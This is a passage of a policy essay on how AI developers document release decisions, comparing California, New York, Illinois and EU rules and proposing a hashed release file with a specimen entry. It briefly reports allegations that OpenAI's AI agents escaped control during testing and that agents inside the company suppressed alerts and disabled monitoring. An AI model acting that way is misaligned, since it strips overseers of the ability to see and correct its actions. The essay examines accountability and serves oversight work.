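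In the remaining episode, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the New York Times that some employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had heard that Microsoft did not get the Deployment Safety Board's approval first. He also said that the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

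The allegation was secondhand, and a reader who presumed that the proper process had been followed now had a flat denial to rely on. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted the denial and warned that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed. Microsoft then reversed itself, and by August 2024 the Office of Senator Warren (2024) was citing its admission in a letter asking Altman for a detailed account of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols.

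A reader who inferred from the missing approval that nobody had reviewed GPT-4 would have been right about the India test but possibly wrong about the wider launch. Shaw had also said that a predecessor of the Deployment Safety Board approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. If he was right, someone who searched only the Board's minutes could have missed the earlier review.

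### Missing or withheld

Murati's conversation with Kwon became public largely by luck, well over a year after she left OpenAI. Nobody had sued over the safety review. The conversation came out because Musk's lawyers wanted to attack Altman's credibility in a dispute about the company's corporate structure.

Employees are another source, but they can lose a lot by speaking. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, its standard exit papers barred departing employees from criticizing the company, or they could lose their shares. He refused to sign, risking shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop the clause. While the clause was in use, outsiders could infer very little from how few former employees complained.

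Audits are a more orderly way to obtain records, because an auditor can ask for the whole file before anything goes wrong, but an outside auditor needs help from people who know what the company has. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI later fired him and two other safety researchers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned the company's oversight committees that fear and unclear rules would weaken third-party accountability. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety and said an internal investigation had found a significant breach, according to CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026). Whichever account is correct, employees may be more cautious the next time they are asked to help an evaluator.

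Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Regulators have begun to challenge this. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentioned reports of a federal investigation of several developers. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of that month, his office announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI for information, in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

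California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. According to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company had admitted to the office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta contrasted this with the 27 incidents disclosed to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

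These are allegations, and they concern OpenAI's testing rather than a decision to release a model. The two totals may also count slightly different things. But if they are comparable, OpenAI knew of about three times as many incidents as the public did, and someone who had read every public report and concluded that there were only 27 incidents would have been badly wrong.

Attorney General Bonta did not get all the records he sought, even with a subpoena. His office complains that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who described an "extensive and transparent effort" that included publishing technical and independent reports, and said the company would keep sharing information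 with the attorney general. The lawsuit came less than seven weeks after the September subpoena, so part of the disagreement may be about speed.

Some of the records Bonta wants may never have existed. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. If so, nobody at OpenAI could have written down a reason for letting the attack continue. Bonta argues that the company had ignored or missed earlier warning signs, which would make the lack of a record a failure in itself. He also points to OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do that, an empty alert log is poor evidence that nothing happened.

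A reviewer who asks for a memo on vetted access gets nothing if the executives never considered vetted access, if they discussed it without taking notes, or if they wrote something damaging that the company's lawyers won't release. The result is the same in each case, so asking again won't help her tell which one happened.

A reviewer may do better to ask whether a memo recording the reasons exists. The company can answer that without revealing secrets. It would also take a risk by falsely signing a statement that it searched and found nothing, since the memo may later come out through an investigator, a lawsuit or a former employee. If the company won't answer, the reviewer should report that she doesn't know whether a record exists, and give the company no credit for one.

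### What the developer should do next

A missing record does not show that a model is dangerous. Destroying all of OpenAI's papers on Astra would not make Astra better at hacking. A missing record can be indirect evidence of danger, since people who skip the paperwork may also have skipped tests that would have found a problem. But the developer can run those tests now, and once it has sound results for the version people are using, the missing record adds very little evidence about the model's safety.

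The most useful remedy is therefore usually a new decision. The people with authority over the release consider the present evidence, including what has happened since launch, and decide whether to keep the model available. They sign and date their reasons and don't present them as the reasons for the original launch. Alejandro Mayorkas did much the same with the asylum program.

The new decision could easily become a formality, like the SEC's second order in *Chenery*, because executives will seldom decide against a product that is already earning money. A company can make that less likely by stating beforehand which test results would lead it to withdraw the model, and by asking someone who did not work on the launch to write the case against keeping it.

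The company should also publish a notice of the gap. One sentence is enough, such as "We have no record from before March 20 that anyone considered vetted access." Without a notice, readers may mistake reasons given later for reasons the company had at the time. But the notice doesn't make the model safer, and a company that publishes one will look worse than a competitor that has the same gap and doesn't disclose it. Reviewers can reduce that disadvantage by criticizing disclosed gaps less harshly than gaps they had to discover themselves.

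A pause protects people more, but it also burdens them more. It makes sense when the missing reasoning concerns a severe danger and the company has no current evidence to replace it. On March 21, the day after its launch, the invented company had no hacking tests of the version it had shipped, so suspending access for a week to run them would have been sensible. By April 20 an outside laboratory had tested that version and found nothing alarming. A pause then would have achieved little, even though the company's file from March still contained just as little.

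A hospital that has built its scheduling around a model can't easily do without it for a week. Similarly, American courts sometimes leave an agency's decision in force during a remand because suspending it would do more harm than the flaw in the explanation. A developer may be able to restrict the model without withdrawing it, such as by closing it to new customers or switching off its riskiest features.

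Withdrawal should depend on evidence about the model itself, such as failed tests, broken safeguards or a severe danger that the developer still can't rule out after a pause. Withdrawing a model to punish missing records would take a useful product away from customers who had done nothing wrong, and would give employees a strong motive to write the missing memo now and backdate it. Developers that have published a model's weights can't withdraw it, so they can mostly choose only between issuing a notice and staying silent, and make a better decision about the next version.

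Outsiders can rarely force a developer to take any of these steps. California is asking for court orders against OpenAI's alleged practices, surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. An order that changed how OpenAI monitors its tests would probably matter more than either penalty.

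## What must already be written down before a model is released

A developer that can't produce a record of its reasons has broken a rule only if it was required to keep one. Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, the European Union has a code of practice for them, and the largest developers have made their own commitments. Almost all of these require a developer to write something by about launch day. Under the state laws, developers must report what they tested and what they found. Under the European code, they must also explain why they went ahead with the release, but the full explanation goes to a regulator and the public may see only a summary.

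### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Launching a model to a few customers counts as deployment, but giving it to outsiders mainly for testing does not.

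The transparency report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the developer took under its framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

The list doesn't include the developer's reason for releasing the model. A developer could report that its model scored 41% on a hacking test, below a limit of 60%, and leave readers to infer that this was why it released the model. The law comes closest to requiring reasons in its rules for the framework, which must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy." The developer must therefore have a review process and follow it, but it doesn't have to keep minutes or record who approved the release.

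California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company must therefore explain raising its hacking limit from 60% to 70%, but not releasing a model that scores 59%. The company can write the explanation weeks after changing the limit, so even this could be an after-the-fact reason.

The law's record-keeping rule applies only when a developer redacts a published document. The developer must then describe and justify the redactions, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule doesn't cover the test logs, drafts and emails behind a system card unless the developer redacted them from the published text.

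Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the confidential channel for submitting them. The summaries could help someone investigating a model like GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI's employees used before the public could. But the developer still does not have to explain its decision.

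The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives developers some reason to keep better records than the law requires, because a company accused of misleading the public would want dated proof of what it believed when it published the card. But its lawyers might also advise employees not to write down doubts that would undermine that defense, so the ban could instead lead to worse records.

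The second provision protects employees whose job is to manage severe safety risks. A large developer must give them an anonymous way to report a substantial danger or a violation of the law. It must send the person who complained monthly updates, and share complaints and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the complaint. An engineer who objected to a launch through this channel would probably leave a dated record, which is more than the law requires for ordinary disagreement in a release meeting. But the engineer would have to believe that the launch posed a substantial danger or broke the law, and trust the channel enough to use it.

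### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, originally had the strongest record-keeping rule of the three state laws. Under the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a large developer had to record the specific tests it used to assess a model, and their results, "as and when reasonably possible." The record had to be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, and the developer had to keep it for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

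The final version of the law dropped that duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it as an amendment on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaces the entire original article with one modeled on California's law (New York State Senate, 2026). The only records a developer must now keep are the unredacted versions of whatever it redacts, for five years.

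The original rule would have supported the record rule more than the reasons rule, since it covered tests but not the reasons for approving a release. It would still have been valuable in a case like OpenAI's o1 system card, because a record detailed enough to repeat the tests would have had to identify the checkpoint, and an investigator could have asked for that record years later.

The amendment also removed a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the original defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The ban did not mention reasons either. But a company would have been wise to write down why it thought a risk was reasonable, because it might have had to show this in court. Maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

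According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, although the wording differs slightly because New York requires the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail." The amended law also lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services make rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office might use this power to restore some of the lost requirements for test records, although the amended law doesn't mention them.

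New York's amended article has no equivalent of California's anonymous channel for employees. This may matter little in practice, because the large developers covered by one law will nearly always be covered by the other.

### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

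The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's law on the framework, the transparency report and the five-year rule for redacted material. Unlike California's law, it also requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with these requirements, including whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

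The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. If a release file exists and is relevant to compliance, the auditor should be able to read it. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls, describe the kind of information reviewed, and explain any material departure from the law's requirements and "its rationale." The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer must also keep the full report for as long as a model is in use plus five years, the same period New York once required for test records.

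This improves on California's law, because someone outside the company will look at internal papers before anything has gone wrong. But the law doesn't require the developer to create those papers. A company that departed from its framework in February could work out its rationale in November, when the auditor asked for one, and the auditor could report it. A careful auditor would say when the company first wrote the rationale down, but the law doesn't require that.

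The law also lets the developer limit the auditor's ability to take notes and to copy or keep documents, and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Developers have good security reasons for these limits, but they are hard to reconcile with the law's instruction to follow generally accepted auditing standards, since financial auditors have to keep their working papers. If the auditor leaves with few notes and the developer later loses the originals, the signed report may be the only evidence of what the auditor saw.

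### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. A company can use the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show it is meeting those duties. Signing is voluntary, and following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The Decoder reported in 2025 that the Commission's AI Office would be able to enforce the Act's rules from August 2026 for new models and a year later for existing ones.

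Before placing a model on the European market, a company that has signed must write a Model Report. One part of it, headed "Reasons for proceeding," has three elements:

- a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins the company allowed
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- a description of how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders influenced the decision and how it used the views of independent evaluators

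None of the state laws requires anything like this. Under the second element, the company must commit in advance to which facts would undermine its case, which makes it harder to substitute a new reason later without anyone noticing. The third element would be especially useful in a case like the restricted launch of GPT-5.6, because the company would have to tell the AI Office whether a government's request had influenced its decision.

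The company must give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market, without redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, but it must still send an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons, while the detailed test results can come later. This order is sensible because dated test results are harder to reinvent than reasons.

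The company also has to decide how it will judge risks before it judges a particular model. It must approve its framework, including criteria for which risks are acceptable, at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. This resembles the study plans some psychologists register in advance, though the company can revise the framework later if it logs how and why. It must also give each update of the Model Report a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. If the company deliberately changes a model enough to require a report update, it must finish that update before releasing the changed version.

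For at least ten years after launch, the company must keep detailed descriptions of the model's design, the systems it is part of, the tests and the safeguards. It must update these descriptions, but the code doesn't clearly require it to keep old versions. The company might satisfy the rule with a description revised in 2029, and an investigator might learn little from it about what the company knew in 2026.

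The company must also "keep track of" its key decisions about risk, but it doesn't need to keep this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. On a strict reading, compiling means gathering notes that already exist. On a looser reading, which a company with poor notes would prefer, an employee could write the history of a decision after the request arrives. The ten-year rule comes before this one in the code and may not cover it.

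In a passage on serious incidents, the drafters warn that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, which is their reason for documenting it beforehand. The same argument applies to the reasons for a release, which are usually spread across more people's inboxes than incident information is.

The public sees much less. A company must publish a summary of its Model Report only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it need not give the reasons for proceeding.

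### What the companies have promised

Neither the state laws nor the code specifies who must approve a release. The code calls for companies to assign responsibility for risk at every level, and suggests that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. It leaves approval to each company's procedures.

OpenAI's procedure requires the Safety Advisory Group's rationale to be in writing before the decision, but does not require the same for the reasons of the chief executive or delegate who approves the release.

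OpenAI promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to document a justification that matches, in nearly the same words, the first two elements of "Reasons for proceeding" in the European code. The code also sets a deadline, which the framework does not, so OpenAI should have the justification in writing by launch for a model sold in Europe.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the fullest statements of reasons that any of the three companies promises to publish. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve them, and the public can read redacted versions. But Anthropic publishes them on a schedule separate from its model releases, so for many releases the public has to wait for the next report or rely on the system card.

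Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reached one of the company's danger thresholds could become generally available only after an internal governance body found the safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses. Because the review comes before approval, some account of the reasons should already exist by then, though outsiders don't normally see it. The February rule left a gap for releases before general availability, as Google's early release of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

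All three states can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so these promises are no longer purely voluntary. If a developer's framework promises to record its advisers' reasoning, failing to do so is a violation. From 2028 an Illinois auditor could ask to see the record. This may be the closest American law comes to requiring a contemporaneous record of reasons.

Holding developers to their own written promises by law has two weaknesses. First, the promise must be in the document that legally counts as the developer's framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary policy, so a promise made only in the latter may not be enforceable. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also showed how much can depend on how a company interprets its own wording. Second, a developer can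 delete an inconvenient promise and publish a justification within 30 days. The law is strictest on the companies that promised most, because a company that never promised to write down its reasons has no such promise to violate.

### The requirements compared

| Rule | What must be written, and when | Who sees it | How long it is kept | Are reasons for the release required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
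| California SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments and results, by launch | Public | Redacted material, 5 years | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Public | Same as California | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Same as California, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Public; auditor sees internal papers | Same as California; audit report for the model's use plus 5 years | Only for departures the auditor finds |
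| EU code of practice | Model Report, by launch; some details up to 15 business days later | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Descriptions of tests and safeguards, 10 years after launch | Yes |
| OpenAI | Advisers' rationale, with their recommendation | Management; staff can request a summary | Legal periods above | Yes, the advisers' reasons |
| Anthropic | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; extra analysis for a much more capable model | Public, with redactions | Legal periods above | Yes |
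| Google DeepMind | Safety case before approval, for a model at a danger threshold | Internal governance body | Legal periods above | Yes, as part of the safety case |

### What an outsider could establish

To see how the rules differ, suppose all those in the table's first four rows were in force and applied to the invented company from earlier. Its chief executive approved the release in a memo on March 9, and the company launched a newer checkpoint on March 20 without repeating the hacking tests.

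Under the state laws, the company would need a framework and a card with summaries of its tests by March 20. The laws would not require the chief executive to write a memo when approving the release, unless the framework had promised one. Someone who saved the card on launch day could prove what the company said then. But the laws require no log of later edits, so someone who first read the card in May would have to rely on the company's honesty or an internet archive to learn what it originally said.

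The European report would reveal much more. The AI Office would have the company's justification by March 20, and its receipt of the document would confirm the date. If the company claimed in April that its real reason had been the benefit to defenders, the AI Office could check whether the March report mentioned it. The company would also have to describe the versions it was releasing and how test scores compared across them, so an honest report would show that hacking tests were missing for the new checkpoint, either in March or when the detailed results arrived.

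Even so, the AI Office would have only the reasons the company gave at launch. An employee could have written the justification on March 19, ten days after the chief executive made up her mind, and still met the deadline. Wilbur Ross gave his reason for the census question on time, and it was still a pretext. The AI Office would need the March 9 memo to check whether the justification matched the chief executive's thinking, and the company might not have treated that memo as part of keeping track of its key decisions.

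A developer could meet several of the other requirements with a document written after the event:

- The justification for changing a framework can come up to 30 days after the change.
- An Illinois auditor can report a rationale that the developer first produced during the audit.
- A European record of key decisions can be compiled on request, and the code doesn't clearly forbid writing parts of it then.
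- An Anthropic Risk Report can discuss a model that the company has already released.

OpenAI's advisory rationale and Google DeepMind's safety case are better in this respect, because each company's procedure requires the document before the decision. But both companies keep these documents internal, so outsiders have to trust that they exist until an auditor, a regulator or a court reads them.

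Decisions to hold a model back are harder still to check. The state transparency reports and the European Model Report are required only when a model launches, so OpenAI did not have to publish a report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which it never released. The European duty to keep track of key decisions might cover such a case, since the code also applies during development, but only the AI Office could ask to see the records.

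None of these rules clearly requires a company to record the options it rejected. The invented company could send the AI Office a thorough justification for a general release without mentioning vetted access, whether or not its executives had considered it.

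## What a developer's internal release file would have to contain

A developer that wanted its release decisions to pass the tests courts apply to agencies would have to write down more than any of these laws requires. Its file would need to preserve the reasons the decision-maker relied on and the evidence available at the time, in a form an outsider could check later. Ziosi and colleagues left record-keeping out of their survey of open problems in AI risk management to keep the work manageable. The most detailed models of record-keeping come from other fields.

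An FDA rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the file on each of the agency's significant decisions to contain the basis for the decision, including reviews, consultants' opinions and minutes of meetings. The file must also contain the recommendations of the individual employees who handled the matter, and these must reveal any serious differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. Applying this rule to an AI company is another analogy, but the FDA, like such a company, decides whether products are safe enough to sell, often using tests that the public can't repeat.

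### What goes into the file

The file has to start with the exact version of the model, not just its product name, because a company may test one checkpoint and ship another, as OpenAI did with o1. It must also describe the filters, tools and standing instructions released with the model, because changing any of them can change the risk.

The test results should include the bad ones and any tests the company abandoned. For each result, a reviewer needs to know the date, the model version, the settings, the margin of error and how the company picked the test questions. An auditor who checks a sample of invoices has to record how she chose them, and the PCAOB gives the example of starting at invoice 452 and taking every 40th one. Without a similar record, a reviewer couldn't tell whether a developer had dropped the hacking tasks its model was best at.

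Under the reasons rule, the file would also have to include the provision of the safety framework that the company applied and how the company interpreted it. That interpretation needs its own date, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

Each risk the company accepts needs its own reason. An executive could write "the benefits outweigh the risks" about almost any model, and the company could later pass off nearly any argument as a fuller explanation of that reason.

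A court applying the arbitrary-or-capricious test would ask about alternatives, as the Supreme Court did about airbags. For a developer, the main alternatives are delaying the launch, limiting it to vetted users, or switching off a risky feature. The file would usually need only a sentence on each, but that sentence should give the real reason for rejecting the option, even if the reason is commercial. If the company rejected a delay because a competitor was about to launch, but wrote only that further testing was unnecessary, it would be recording a pretext.

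Agencies can usually keep their internal debates private, so a developer that included dissent in its file would do more than courts require of agencies. Dissent is worth including because a reviewer can learn a great deal from what worried the company's own experts. Dissenters should write their own objections, since the people who won the argument may understate them. The FDA lets employees file memos giving their own views.

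Finally, the file should record who approved the release, when they approved it, and what they read before deciding, particularly if it was a two-page summary of 400 pages of results. Auditors have to list all their significant findings in a single completion document, with references to the supporting papers. A developer could do the same, so that a chief executive has something short enough to read and a reviewer can still find the details.

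### Making the dates credible

RAPS's *Good Documentation Practices*, a guide for regulated industries, advises dating documents in real time and never backdating or postdating them. That is sensible advice, but the date typed on a memo is weak evidence of when it was written if the company controls the computer.

A developer can do better with a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the text. Suppose a company finishes a decision memo on March 19. It locks the memo, calculates the hash and sends only the hash to an outsider, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. In October, a reviewer calculates the hash of the memo the company gives her. If it matches, the company had that exact memo by March 19, even though the outsider never saw a word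 of it. (A very short document needs some random characters added first. Otherwise someone who suspected that it said either "approved" or "refused" could hash both words and see which one matched.)

A matching hash shows the latest date on which anyone could have written the memo, but not that the memo was true or that the chief executive read it. A dishonest company could deposit the hashes of two memos, one warning about hacking and one dismissing the danger, and later produce whichever was convenient. To prevent this, the company could deposit the hash of a numbered index to the whole file, so that a reviewer would notice a missing document and ask for it.

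The company can hash the model's weights too, but a customer can't check the weights of a model that runs on the company's servers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures of models, which they could use to confirm that customers are getting the model the auditors examined.

Under the FDA's rule, nobody may alter or remove a completed document, and any revision goes into a new one. If a tester at an AI company finds in April that she miscounted in March, the file should likewise contain both numbers, with the date and reason for the correction. The FDA also gives "no status or effect" to employees' memos that are not in the file. This gives employees a strong reason to file their memos, but the same rule would be too lenient for an AI company, because an embarrassing email would not count if somebody left it out.

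### A specimen entry

Suppose that the invented company from earlier had repeated its hacking tests after it switched to checkpoint B. Its framework forbids general release of a model that scores 60% or more. The entry for that decision might look like this, with names in place of the job titles:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Checkpoint B, with filter version 12. Hashes of both are in the index. |
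| Framework provision | Version 2.1, hacking limit of 60%. The safety team reads this as one attempt per task, because the professionals used for comparison had one attempt each. |
| Main result, March 17 | The model solved 94 of 200 tasks, or 47%. The 95% margin of error runs from 40% to 54%. |
| Unfavorable result, March 18 | With ten attempts per task, the model solved 29 of 50 tasks, or 58%. The margin runs from 44% to 72%. Testers used every fourth task. |
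| Objection, senior tester, March 18 | "Attackers will try more than once. We can't say the ten-attempt score is below 60%. We should wait a week and run the other 150 tasks." |
| Reply, head of safety, March 19 | The filters block nearly all harmful requests, and the company suspends an account after three blocked requests. Few attackers will get ten attempts. The tester is right that the ten-attempt score is uncertain. |
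| Alternatives | The chief executive rejected a week's delay because a competitor launches on March 24 and she thinks the filters are adequate until then. She rejected vetted access because vetting customers would take a month. |
| Decision | The chief executive approved general release on March 19 at 4:10 p.m., after reading this entry and the filter report. Testers must finish the ten-attempt test by March 27. She will suspend the model if it scores 60% or more. |
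| Dissent | The senior tester maintains her objection. |

The tester has a good argument. Fifty tasks are too few to show whether the ten-attempt score is above or below the limit, and a banned attacker may be able to open another account. Many people would have waited the week. But anyone who reads the entry can see where they disagree with the chief executive, which they couldn't do if the company had published only the 47%.

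If critics complained in April, the company could publish the figures it had in March on how often suspended users returned. Those figures would help explain the reply it had already given to the tester.

The company could not say that it had launched the model to help defenders, because nobody mentioned defenders in the entry. The chief executive would need other evidence from March that the wish to help defenders had influenced her. She could use the argument in a new entry, dated April, about whether to keep the model available.

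If the model solved 102 of the 200 tasks (51%) in the longer test on March 26, the company could cite that score as evidence about the model and take credit for having ordered the test, but it couldn't call the score a reason for the March 20 launch. If the model scored 64%, the company might argue that the limit had always applied only to single attempts, and the entry supports that reading of the framework. But the chief executive had also committed to suspending the model at 60%, so keeping it available would be a new decision, and she would have to explain why she had changed her mind.

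The entry would also show that the company was being misleading if it announced that every result had been well below the limit, or that all of its safety staff had supported the launch.

### What a reviewer would do with the file

A reviewer would first check that the file is complete and concerns the right model by comparing the hashes with those the outsider held, looking for gaps in the index, and confirming that customers were using checkpoint B. She could then trace one risk through the file. She would count the solved tasks in the raw logs, check that the 60% limit came from the framework in force on March 19, and ask the tester whether the objection in the file was the one the tester had written. Finally, she would compare the entry with the system card.

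Brundage and colleagues propose much of this for audits of frontier developers. The auditors would rerun a sample of the company's own tests and read its release checklists, decision records and escalation logs, which record concerns staff raised with their superiors. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. If it refused access without adequate justification, the auditors would draw an adverse inference, subject to a fair process for settling disagreements.

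They describe four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks testing a system and mostly take the company's word for the rest, which costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The second level takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. A release file would be most useful at the second level, because auditors would examine the company's decisions as well as its models. They could report, for instance, that they had "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment."

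A second-level audit should catch sloppy work and selective use of favorable tests, but Brundage and colleagues don't expect it to catch long-running concealment. At the highest level, auditors would rely on logs that reveal tampering and on unannounced inspections, but such audits still appeared infeasible in January 2026. For now, a company determined to deceive its auditors could probably keep a convincing false file if its testers went along with it.

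### Delay

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, warns that accumulated record-keeping imposes a "scrutability tax" on agencies in the form of delay, cost and defensive documentation. A recent revision of the American air-quality standard for fine particles took three years to change one number. Officials processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, although the law requires only a concise general statement.

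A release file should take far less work, since it involves no public comments. Somebody could probably write the specimen entry in an afternoon, because the company had already run the tests and debated the decision. Files are also quicker to assemble electronically than on paper, which the Federal Register notice gives as one reason for shortening the auditors' deadline. OpenAI spent several weeks strengthening Astra's safeguards, and a few days of paperwork would have added little to that time.

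The more serious risk is that the file grows gradually, with each embarrassing incident adding another form until people fill them all in without thinking. A developer could limit this by keeping full files only for models that reach a danger threshold, and by deciding beforehand which updates need a new entry. Caputo proposes a similar trigger for government agencies that use AI, which would specify when a model update changes the agency's rule enough to require new procedures. A developer would normally need a new entry after two more weeks of training, but not after changing the color of the chat window.

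### Staff who stop writing candidly

A tester who knows that outsiders may read her objection might soften it or raise it only in conversation. She may worry more about her own managers. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which became public on October 1, 2026, has probably increased such worries, although the two sides disagree about what happened.

OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety and wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face break-in.

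The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, which he described as his job. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In their joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to the press and said that such abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

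Outsiders can't tell from public statements who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, and employers often have good reasons not to discuss personnel matters in detail. None of the three has said that OpenAI punished them for an objection in a release file. But whoever is right, a tester deciding whether to write such an objection needs to know what she can safely write and show to an auditor, and she can learn little about that from the public accounts.

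A developer could set out in advance what belongs in the file and who may discuss it with outsiders. It could also give dismissed employees specific reasons in writing. Korbak's account and OpenAI's would be much easier to compare if both sides had a dated letter giving those reasons.

The FDA's rule also lets employees who have worked on a matter keep access to its file, so a dissenter could check that nobody had removed her memo. The FDA requires her to sign the memo, though, and a nervous employee might prefer to give her name only to an outside auditor. The rule excludes intemperate remarks and undocumented charges. That keeps files readable, but a manager could misuse this restriction to exclude an objection that was merely blunt. Some people will stay quiet even with every protection, so a reviewer should still interview staff in private.

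### Lawsuits and legal advice

If someone used checkpoint B to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would want to use the specimen entry against the company. It records a 58% score, a warning from a senior tester and the chief executive's worry about a competitor. A company lawyer might reasonably advise her not to create such a document.

Without the entry, the lawyers might still get the test logs and the tester's emails, and they could question her under oath. But the company would have no document from March showing that anyone had answered her. Whether the entry helped or hurt the company would depend on the quality of the reply, which gives the company a reason to write a better one. On balance, though, a careless company would be legally safer without a file, so fear of lawsuits will discourage the companies that most need a file from keeping one.

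Sending the whole release file through a company's lawyers would not keep all of it secret. American courts protect confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer on a test report doesn't turn it into legal advice. A company also generally can't quote part of a protected document to defend itself and withhold the rest. Showing legal advice to an auditor may end the protection. It would be simpler to keep legal advice in separate memos and record in the release file only that the company took advice, and when. If the advice was the real reason for the decision, the file would also have to include at least an outline of it.

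### Files written for the reviewer

People who know that someone will inspect their work may focus on making it look right, as the forecasters who were accountable only for their process may have done. A release file written this way may offer a reassuring explanation for every test and record that every dissenter eventually agreed.

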